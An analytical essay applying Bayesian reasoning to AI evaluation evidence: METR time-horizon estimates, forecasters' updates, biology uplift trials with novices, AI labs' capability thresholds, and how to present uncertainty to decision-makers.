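In August 2025, after GPT-5 scored an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called the figure "strong evidence" against a forecast of ever-faster growth, which implied a horizon of four hours by the end of the year. That seems a lot to conclude from one data point, but the commenter also argued that no bigger model was likely to appear that year. The conclusion held up, since Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only a little over an hour the following February, though that doesn't show how strong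 the evidence was in August.

An imprecise estimate can still rule out a value that is far enough away. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, with an interval that ended at 4 hours 41 minutes, so the result counted strongly against that fast scenario. He also judged from the trend that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. When METR re-estimated GPT-5 on the new tasks five months later, the top of the interval was exactly eight hours, which weakened the evidence against the fast scenario.

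### A forecast and its revision

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, left a more useful record because she published a range of outcomes in advance. On January 14, 2026, she estimated that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. On March 5, she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The main new evidence was the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

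A rough Bayesian benchmark is easiest to calculate in doublings. Cotra's January range implies an SD of about 0.84 doublings. A steady rise from Opus 4.5's five hours to 24 hours at the end of the year would have reached about seven hours when Opus 4.6 appeared in early February. The new estimate was 0.83 doublings above that path, and its interval implies an SD of about 0.93. If all of Cotra's uncertainty concerned how far above or below the path the leading model would be, the updating weight is:

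$$k = \frac{0.84^2}{0.84^2 + 0.93^2} \approx 0.45$$

Her forecast should then have risen by 0.37 doublings, from 24 hours to about 31. If she had treated the 12-hour estimate as exact, her forecast would have risen to about 43 hours.

Most of the increase to 100 hours must therefore reflect a faster assumed pace. METR published its new doubling times on January 29, between the forecast and the revision. Starting from 12 hours in early February, the doubling time for models since 2023 gives about 70 hours by the end of the year, and the one for models since 2024 gives about 155. Someone who accepted the Opus 4.6 estimate in full and extended the recent pace would forecast roughly 100. People in forecasting experiments tend to overreact in this way, although they underreact when they judge what produced the same data.

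But Cotra relied on evidence other than the headline figure, which she said she did not take literally. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Elsewhere, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Nobody can say exactly how much more likely those achievements were under fast progress than under slow progress, so the calculation cannot establish that she overreacted.

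Cotra's January forecast may have had the opposite error. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her estimate a little because recent growth might have been faster. At the growth rate METR later published for models since 2023, Opus 4.5's five-hour time horizon would have grown to about 42 hours by the end of the year, slightly above her 80th percentile.

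So far, the outcome lies between the two forecasts. A working week of 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above the January estimate and 1.3 below 100 hours. But other models may have longer horizons than GPT-6 Astra, and METR's new tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind. She also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful at such lengths, because people usually split projects lasting months into smaller pieces.

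### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

The sharpest recent criticism of the chart, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate with internal data that OpenAI and Google released on how their AI systems perform on real work. For the same models, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

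By his reconstruction, the leading horizon on September 1 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes.

Naam extrapolated the METR figures in these comparisons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, not from models' attempts at METR's tasks. An 80% horizon also depends on the choice of curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives could double it, although that would widen the gap.

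Impossible tasks might explain part of the gap, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If one in ten internal tasks is impossible, a model must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a *β* of 0.6, this alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of about three, so a factor of 33 would need further explanation.

Much of that explanation may be familiar. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that its human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR's study of AI-written software fixes also found that models do worse when people judge the result. Naam's figures are strong evidence against reading a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do 27 hours of an employee's ordinary work, but METR had never endorsed that reading.

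The growth rates matter more for interpreting the chart's trend. If the ratio stayed at 33, or about five doublings, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark horizon by about 18 months at the November pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continued, the benchmark trend would be a poor guide to progress on real work. But four months is only slightly more than one doubling at the November pace, so modest errors in either series could create or hide the difference in growth.

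One objection from Naam's critics is that the gap may be smaller at Anthropic. He could not test this because Anthropic has not published comparable data and METR's assessment of the company is heavily redacted.

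## Biology trials and laboratories' risk thresholds

METR's time-horizon tasks test models working alone. Whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon also depends on the novice, so the most direct evidence comes from trials in which some people have a model's help and others don't. These trials are slow and expensive, and even the largest has far fewer participants than most benchmarks have questions.

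### Nine successes among 153 novices

The largest public trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. For these tasks, 77 randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

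The main measure was the share of each group that completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three. Because so few finished, the researchers then fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
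| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Bayesian estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

"AI made no significant difference" and "AI probably helped a little" are both fair summaries of these data. The Bayesian model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind, but the researchers chose that analysis after the fact, and its interval includes a 26% reduction in success. The difference in growing cells was significant only among regular attenders, and it was one of several comparisons. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

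One of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026) that AI seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on finishing all three core tasks, which surprised many experts. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, likewise reports no significant advantage but a positive trend. A limited search found no public statement from an official or AI developer about how the trial changed a decision.

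A second trial that appeared the same month could give a reader the opposite impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding tasks on a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI as without it.

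The two trials' results are compatible, since knowing what to do is different from doing it by hand. In the laboratory trial, the groups with and without AI both rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What a null result rules out

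Suppose a model fails all of 30 attempts at a dangerous task. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of 30 failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

A 9.5% success rate would be enough for a persistent attacker, who would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. When every attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures. If the 30 attempts were ten tries at each of three tasks, they would provide even less evidence about other tasks.

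Comparing two groups is harder still. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate.

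Given nine successes, a split of four and five is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds of success. A reader who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 30%. If the alternative is a tripling instead, that probability should be about 14%. A reader who hears only that the difference was "not significant" should still give the doubling about 40%. Reporting the counts therefore helps both readers who might dismiss a null result from a small trial and those who would take it as proof of safety.

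### Forecasts made before the result

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
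| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The forecast of 27% was clearly too high, since the 95% interval for the group with AI runs from about 2% to 13%. But the trial did not rule out the ratio of 2.3, which is within its interval for the ratio. The result is better evidence that the tasks were hard for novices than that AI did not help them. The virologists were the furthest off on success rates, yet the ratio of their forecasts was close to 1.32, the researchers' Bayesian estimate for the core tasks.

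Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. This is the closest thing to a direct test of how specialists update on a real AI evaluation. There was no comparison group and the forecasters also saw each other's predictions, so it was not an experiment.

The forecasters changed their estimates a lot for the quantity the trial had measured. For a repeat in 2026 with newer models, their median forecast for the group with AI was 7%. If a reader gave an original forecast of 27% the weight of about 13 observations, updating on the trial by Bayes' rule would lower it to about 8% for the 2025 models. The forecasters' median was slightly lower, even though it was for better models. They may have overreacted to the null result or expected little from a year of progress, but a group median can't show which.

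The forecasters changed their estimates less for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, because a trial of 2025 models in a stocked laboratory is only distantly related to an outbreak three years later. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%.

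An earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, shows how hard it is to hold people to reactions they state in advance. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The virology test was one of thirteen scenarios, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

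Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. Later testing showed that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so. Given that result, the experts' forecasts, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5%. But the 77 forecasters in the later survey, which began after o3's release, started from a median of 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak was broader.

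That looks like severe underreaction, but the two panels differed, and forecasters may have been counting on safeguards. Abandoning a conditional forecast can also be reasonable. Someone who expects a result in 2032 probably imagines it arriving after seven more years of progress in everything else. If it arrives in 2025, the test was probably easier than it seemed, so the result is weaker evidence of a dangerous ability. The laboratory trial supports this interpretation, since models of the same generation gave novices little measurable help. However, anyone can use the same argument to dismiss an alarming result. Forecasters could guard against that by stating in advance how they would react to an early result.

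### Sixteen colleagues and a score of 0.613

AI companies must use evidence like this to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has published the most about how it does so. Its February 2026 risk report describes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. The ratio of the two scores was 2.53, below the threshold of 2.8 that Anthropic had set.

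A ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%. If the 13-point margin is one standard error, a reader with no prior view should put the chance that the true score is above 70% at about 30%. If it is half of a 95% interval, the chance is about 15%. Uncertainty about the internet group's score would change both figures. Anthropic did not treat the result as a pass. It applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because, based on its tests as a whole, it could no longer rule out the need for them.

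Anthropic handled a borderline result differently when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, whose designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The result therefore could not rule out equivalence, though it did not prove it either. Anthropic then relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff, and reported that none of them thought the model met the company's threshold.

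METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives details showing that the survey is weaker evidence than its small sample alone would suggest. Respondents judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it.

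Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure. But some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the question too, and following up only the worrying answers can correct errors in only one direction. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people state any percentage.

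A company can also change the threshold. By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reported that Anthropic acknowledged its models may give such groups significant help but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but an outsider who sees only "threshold not met" in two successive reports cannot tell whether the company's beliefs about its models have changed.

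### From "less than 2" to a threshold met

Anthropic's assessment of its own research speed changed twice in 2026. In February, it estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been relatively steady for about a year. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2, the level at which its threshold applies. SiliconANGLE noted that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

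The private version of the August report was less reassuring. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of the report's figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but "less than two" hides a probability of crossing the threshold that might not be far below one half.

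In November, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 in Anthropic's benchmark scores, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the logarithm of the speed-up follows a bell curve, that interval implies a little over a one-in-three chance that the true figure exceeds 2. Bot Mutiny reported that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR offered two explanations: earlier figures may have understated Anthropic's progress, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and said that it wouldn't be surprised by an overall figure near 1.3 or 3.

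Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out most of this uncertainty. It opened with the statement that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was about well-specified tasks, and benchmarks made up of such tasks may exaggerate progress in ordinary work.

Specialists differed in how much the assessment changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor updates because he already expected something similar. He noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz argued that anyone making a major update was probably right to do so but must have made a mistake earlier. Under Bayes' rule, a major update doesn't imply an earlier mistake, because a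 forecaster who gives 10% to each of ten unrelated surprises should expect one of them to happen, and to change their mind a lot when it does. To show that Greenblatt's forecast was a mistake, a critic would have to identify evidence that he underweighted at the time.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares successive versions of the securities filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met. In the first, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. On November 10, it added the declaration, which it based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called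 this assessment uncertain.

These statements are compatible, because Anthropic's policy covers a doubling that the company observes or expects. Using an expectation as a threshold is sensible when benchmarks lag behind the research that produces them. But the change from "not met" in August to "met" in November need not mean that Anthropic's estimate of current progress rose much, because the company had moved from measuring past acceleration to forecasting future acceleration. It did not publish how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not disclose the forecasts it had seen. Outside readers therefore cannot calculate whether Anthropic over- or underreacted to its evidence.

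### When a 5% chance is enough

A declaration or a delayed release is an action, and the right action depends on costs as well as beliefs. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cost 20 times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one. If the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*, the expected cost of releasing it is 20*p* and the expected cost of delaying is 1 − *p*. Delay is the better choice when

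$$20p > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

Suppose an executive thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous. A small test then gives a worrying result that is three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Bayes' rule raises the 2% to 5.8%, so the executive should delay the release. The executive's belief moved by less than four percentage points, though delaying a product because of one weak test might look like panic to an observer. A colleague who misread the same test and jumped to 40% would also delay, so only a record of their probabilities could show that the colleague overreacted.

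The opposite can happen after a reassuring result. A reader who falls from 50% to 30% after the laboratory trial should still treat the doubling as a real possibility. Someone who tracked only decisions would think that reader stubborn. Going from even odds to 1 in 21 takes evidence that is 20 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. Thirty failures in 30 attempts provide that evidence if an unsafe model would succeed 9.5% of the time. If it would succeed 3% of the time, they lower the probability only to about 29%.

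By the same arithmetic, the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey were too coarse, because knowing that everyone's estimate is below 50% hardly helps with a decision that changes at 5%. The arithmetic also supports the company's caution about Opus 4. With a 15% to 30% chance that the model was above the threshold, stricter safeguards were worthwhile as long as wrongly omitting them would do at least six times as much harm as wrongly applying them.

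The ratio of 20 is an illustration, and people will disagree about the real one. A company that loses sales during a delay may put it much lower than a public health official would. At a ratio of 5, the turning point rises to 17%. Companies can also choose something between release and delay, such as adding safeguards, restricting who can use the model or running another test. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was keeping one powerful model internal without slowing its overall development.

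Caution about the consequences of error should enter the calculation only once. If evaluators round a 3% probability up to 10% to be safe, executives whose turning point is 5% will delay a release that their own values favour. A capability threshold set low as an early warning adds more caution. Evaluators can avoid this repeated caution by reporting the probability they believe and leaving decision-makers to weigh the consequences.

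A false alarm on Anthropic's research threshold may have fairly minor consequences. Zinner describes the planned response as recording critical development activity, watching for security threats from staff and AI systems, and doing more research on security and alignment. None of these requires the company to stop training models. A company preparing to sell shares may also have legal reasons to disclose a risk early. Anthropic could therefore have declared the threshold met while quite unsure that its research would double in speed, so the declaration is weak evidence of how confident it was.

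## Whether Bayesian-style presentation helps

When a company announces only that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, readers have to guess the probabilities behind that result. An evaluator could instead ask readers what they expect, show them the result, and then show them what they should now believe under Bayes' rule, given their expectation and the result. This would take each reader a minute or two, so even a modest benefit might justify it.

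### Four displays and 4,800 people

In 2020, Kim and colleagues tested two aids of this kind on 4,800 US workers recruited online and paid 80 cents each. Every participant learned one survey figure. Half were told that 42% of residents in assisted-living centers have dementia, a figure attributed to a national health agency. The rest were told that 37% of American adults want third-trimester abortion to be illegal in all circumstances, a figure attributed to a media outlet. In a preliminary study, 200 people had picked the dementia figure as the least suspicious of six and the abortion figure as the most suspicious. The researchers also varied the sample size, using either 158 or 5,208 people.

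Two-thirds of the participants first stated a prior, giving a best guess and dragging the ends of a slider to show how unsure they were. They then saw the figure in one of four displays:

| Display | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | The percentage on a scale, with the sample size in text |
| Shaded interval | The percentage with a 95% range, shaded to show which values were more likely |
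| Uncertainty analogy | The shaded interval, plus a sentence comparing the information in the data with the information in the participant's prior |
| Posterior visualization | The shaded interval, plus a second one showing the posterior that Bayes' rule derives from the participant's own prior and the data, with a short explanation |

On the next screen, participants gave their best guess and range again. The researchers then measured how far these final beliefs were from the Bayesian posterior, using the logarithm of the KL divergence. The table shows how much closer the two aids brought people than the shaded interval alone, in standard deviations:

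| Survey | Uncertainty analogy | Posterior visualization |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia, 158 people | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion, 158 people | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Dementia, 5,208 people | no reliable effect | 0.21 |
| Abortion, 5,208 people | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |

The shaded interval did no better on average than the point estimate shown with its sample size, for either topic or either sample size. It did make people's answers about dementia more consistent.

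These effects are small. If you pick one person who saw the posterior visualization of the small dementia survey and one who saw only the shaded interval, the first will be closer to the Bayesian posterior 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Yet the people who saw the posterior visualization saw the correct answer just before they gave their own. Some may have disagreed with it, and others may not have looked closely, since the task took less than four minutes on average.

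The posterior visualization mainly improved people's best guesses. More participants came within two percentage points of the Bayesian mean with this display than with any other, and the fewest did so with the point estimate. Participants made larger errors in the spread of their beliefs. Most ended up with a variance 10% to 50% too large, and neither aid clearly reduced this error.

The slider may explain some of the error. With 5,208 people, the correct 95% range is about 2.7 percentage points wide. A variance 50% too large widens it to 3.3 points, a difference that is hard to show on a 100-point scale. But an error of that size adds only about 0.04 to the KL divergence, whereas the average log divergence for the small surveys corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.5. Many participants must therefore have been much further off, in either their best guess or their spread.

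Distrust is a likely reason why neither aid worked for the large abortion survey, and Kim and colleagues found partial support for this. But the same topic with 158 people gave the best results in the experiment, so distrust must matter more when the sample is large. Suppose a participant thinks the media outlet's figure has an additional error, in either direction, with an SD of 4 points. With 158 people, the sampling error is already 3.8 points, so this doubt only halves the information the survey provides. With 5,208 people, the sampling error is 0.7 points, and the same doubt reduces the information by a factor of about 37. A posterior calculated by taking the large survey at face value would then be far too narrow for this participant, who could reasonably ignore it.

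Stating a prior seemed to help by itself. As a group, people who had stated one came closer to the Bayesian posterior than the 1,600 who had not, for whom the researchers assumed a common prior estimated from the other participants. This comparison can't show that any individual reasoned better. The 2019 experiments by Kim, Walls and colleagues had found no reliable difference, but asking people for a prior takes almost no effort.

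### The 40-task score with both aids

Consider again the reader who expects a pass rate of 20%, with a prior worth 20 tasks, and then learns that the model passed 20 of 40. A display with both aids might look like this:

| Part of the display | Text or chart |
|---|---|
| Your expectation | About 20%, probably between 6% and 40% |
| Test result | 20 of 40 tasks passed, or 50% (95% confidence interval 35% to 65%) |
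| Uncertainty analogy | This test contains twice as much information as your expectation |
| Posterior visualization | A shaded range from 28% to 53%, centered near 40% |

The analogy leaves the reader to turn "twice as much" into an estimate. If the data contain *m* times as much information as the prior, the updating weight is:

$$k = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

With a multiplier (*m*) of 2, the reader should move two-thirds of the way from 20% to 50%. For someone in the dementia experiment whose prior was worth 12 people, *m* was about 13 with the small survey and 434 with the large one, so the correct weights on the survey result were 0.93 and 0.998. The second multiplier is 33 times as large as the first, but the reader should move almost the same distance in both cases.

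This may be why the analogy did not help with the large surveys, although Kim and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to calculate with big numbers. They found that people who saw the analogy were the most likely to overshoot, moving from their prior past the survey figure. A sentence such as "go two-thirds of the way" would avoid the calculation, but the experiment did not include one.

About 95% of participants had priors weaker than the data, so the experiment provides little evidence about readers with firm expectations, who are common in AI companies. A researcher who has tested many earlier models might have a prior worth 200 tasks, five times as much information as the 40-task test. With that prior, the researcher should raise their estimate only from 20% to 25%.

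### Error bars and pooled estimates

Evaluators have mostly worked on the more basic problem of getting the intervals right. In 2024, Miller recommended that they use standard errors that account for related questions, sample several answers per question, compare models question by question, and calculate beforehand how many questions a test needs.

Miller illustrated the comparison with two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought. The last column below adds a Bayesian calculation from his figures, for a reader with no prior view:

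| Test | Questions | Galleon's lead (points) | 95% confidence interval | Chance that Dreadnought is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5,000 | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 | under 0.1% |
| Programming | 164 | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 | 93% |
| Multilingual mathematics | 2,500 | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 | 94% |

Dreadnought has the higher raw score on two of the three tests, and its leads are wider than Galleon's lead on the third. With confidence intervals added, Galleon looks better, because only its win is statistically significant. But a reader who sees "not significant" twice may conclude that the models are equal on those two tests, when Dreadnought is probably better at both.

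Bowyer and colleagues consider probabilities like those in the last column a main benefit of Bayesian methods. However, they found the non-Bayesian Wilson interval performed as well as the Bayesian one for a single model answering unrelated questions. Much of the improvement in that case comes from a formula suited to small samples. The Bayesian methods had a clearer advantage when questions came in related groups or when two models answered the same small set.

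In *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, goes further and presents software for multilevel Bayesian models. These estimate all the parts of an evaluation together, so that each part informs the others. Suppose an AI model passes around 20% of tasks in most categories, and the spread between categories gives this pattern as much weight as 20 tasks with 4 passes. In another category, the model passes 3 of 5 tasks. Its raw score there is 60%, but the pooled estimate is (4 + 3)/(20 + 5), or 28%.

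Pooling guards against overreaction to results from only five tasks. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the evaluator may be looking for categories in which a model is unusually strong, and pooling would hide a real strength until more results came in. A report that uses pooling should therefore also print the raw counts.

Luettgau and colleagues also show that a simple average can hide differences between subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is 78%, mainly because most of them tested reasoning. The multilevel estimate of overall performance is midway between the two subjects' scores, and its interval includes both.

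In their example, the capability threshold is a score of 25%, so a model at 24.9% would count as harmless and one at 25.1% as risky. If each score came from 1,000 tasks, a reader with no prior view should put the chance that the true success rate exceeds 25% at about 48% for the first model and 54% for the second. Reporting those probabilities would show that the two models pose nearly the same risk.

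Bayesian reports can also cause errors. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one model passes 10 of 20 tasks and another passes 100 of 200. The first model's interval is about 30% to 70%, and the second's is about 43% to 57%, so the first contains the second. Under this rule, the models count as equivalent, even though their true pass rates could differ by 20 points in either direction.

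*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares multilevel models with three other methods. On a benchmark of AI agent tasks, the multilevel estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from one rival method. According to the paper, evaluators still rarely use multilevel models.

### Guidance for evaluators, not readers

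Official guidance published in 2026 calls for measures of uncertainty but does not require Bayesian ones. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. NIST advises evaluators to choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. NIST demonstrates a type of model that also estimates each question's difficulty, which can expose faulty questions.

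Neither NAAIMES nor NIST says much about how people read evaluation results. NAAIMES puts interpretation outside the scope of its document. NIST wrote its draft on benchmark testing mainly for technical staff, though it also invited comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists.

One of NAAIMES's recommendations could make small samples more common. As a starting point, it suggests that evaluators use 70% to 80% of a benchmark's items to refine their prompts and settings, and keep only 20% to 30% for the final score. This prevents a real bias, because a score is misleading if the evaluator has tuned the test on the same questions. But a benchmark of 200 items then gives a score based on only 40 to 60. (NAAIMES notes that very large benchmarks don't need such a big share for tuning.)

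The type of interval can also be unclear. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for small evaluations, uses the term "confidence interval" throughout for simplicity, although some of its intervals are credible intervals. Using one term for both does little harm with a flat prior, which treats every pass rate as equally likely, but matters more when the evaluator has built earlier knowledge into the prior.

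In that case, readers can count the same knowledge twice. Suppose an evaluator combines the 20 passes in 40 tasks with the record of earlier models and publishes an estimate of 40%. The reader in the example already had that record in mind. If they treat 40% as the raw score on 40 tasks and update again, they will arrive at 33%, even though the evaluator's 40% was already correct.

Researchers disagree about whether evaluators should use such priors. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors, so only the test results determine the error bars. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a flat prior is often hard to defend, because the difficulty of the test and the record of similar models already make some scores more likely than others. They prefer mildly informative priors and point out that critics can examine a stated prior. In published scores, a flat prior lets readers add their own knowledge without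 counting any of it twice. Decision-makers usually have some relevant knowledge beforehand and should use it.

### Three priors and one threshold

Committee members rarely share the same prior. Suppose three members of a release committee see the model pass 20 of 40 tasks, and the capability threshold is a true pass rate of 50%. Each member would add safeguards if the model had at least a 1 in 21 chance of being above the threshold, which is the right cutoff when missing a danger is 20 times as bad as taking a needless precaution.

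| Member's prior | Estimate after 20 of 40 | Chance of being above 50% | Passes needed for the member to add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 20%, worth 20 tasks | 40% | 6% | 20 |
| No view | 50% | 50% | 15 |
| Expects 60%, worth 20 tasks | 53% | 70% | 12 |

The members disagree widely about the probability, but all three would add safeguards. If the model passed 11 tasks or fewer, all three would decide against adding them, so the choice of prior affects the decision only for scores from 12 to 19. A display that averaged the three priors would hide this, while one that showed the results for each prior separately would let the committee see whether its disagreement affects the decision.

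Medical researchers have measured how often the prior changes a conclusion. *Understanding Bayesian analysis of clinical trials* describes a study in which Yarnell and colleagues reanalyzed 82 trials. They called a result positive if the treatment had more than a 50% chance of a clinically important benefit. Of the 78 originally negative trials, 7 became positive with skeptical priors and 20 with enthusiastic priors.

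US drug regulation offers one model for how to choose a prior. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) summarizes the FDA's January draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). According to this summary, companies may define success as a posterior probability, but they have to justify the prior and work out before the trial how the design would perform. An AI developer and a regulator could likewise agree on a prior before a dangerous-capability evaluation, so that the developer couldn't choose a convenient one after seeing the score.

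### Bad priors and missing errors

A posterior visualization can make a bad prior look well founded. The policymakers Vivalt and Coville studied were more confident in their expectations than the evidence justified. Suppose a similar reader expects a pass rate of 20% and claims as much certainty as 200 tasks would provide. After 20 passes in 40 tasks, the display would show an estimate of 25%, with a range from 20% to 31%, which would appear to confirm that the reader had almost nothing to learn.

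The calculation is correct for that prior, so the display needs to help the reader question the prior itself. It could print the probability of a score at least that high under that prior. For the original reader, with a prior worth 20 tasks, the chance of at least 20 passes was about 1 in 90. For the overconfident reader, it was about 1 in 8,000, which should prompt them to ask whether their expectations were wrong or the test was flawed.

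The wording of a Bayesian result can also steer readers. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* gives the example of a trial in which a treatment reduced the odds of death by 44%, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). For a reader with no prior view, the data give about a 95% chance that the treatment reduces deaths. For a skeptic whose prior is centered on no effect and contains as much information as the trial, the chance is about 87%. A company could make a weak result sound strong by quoting only the 95% figure.

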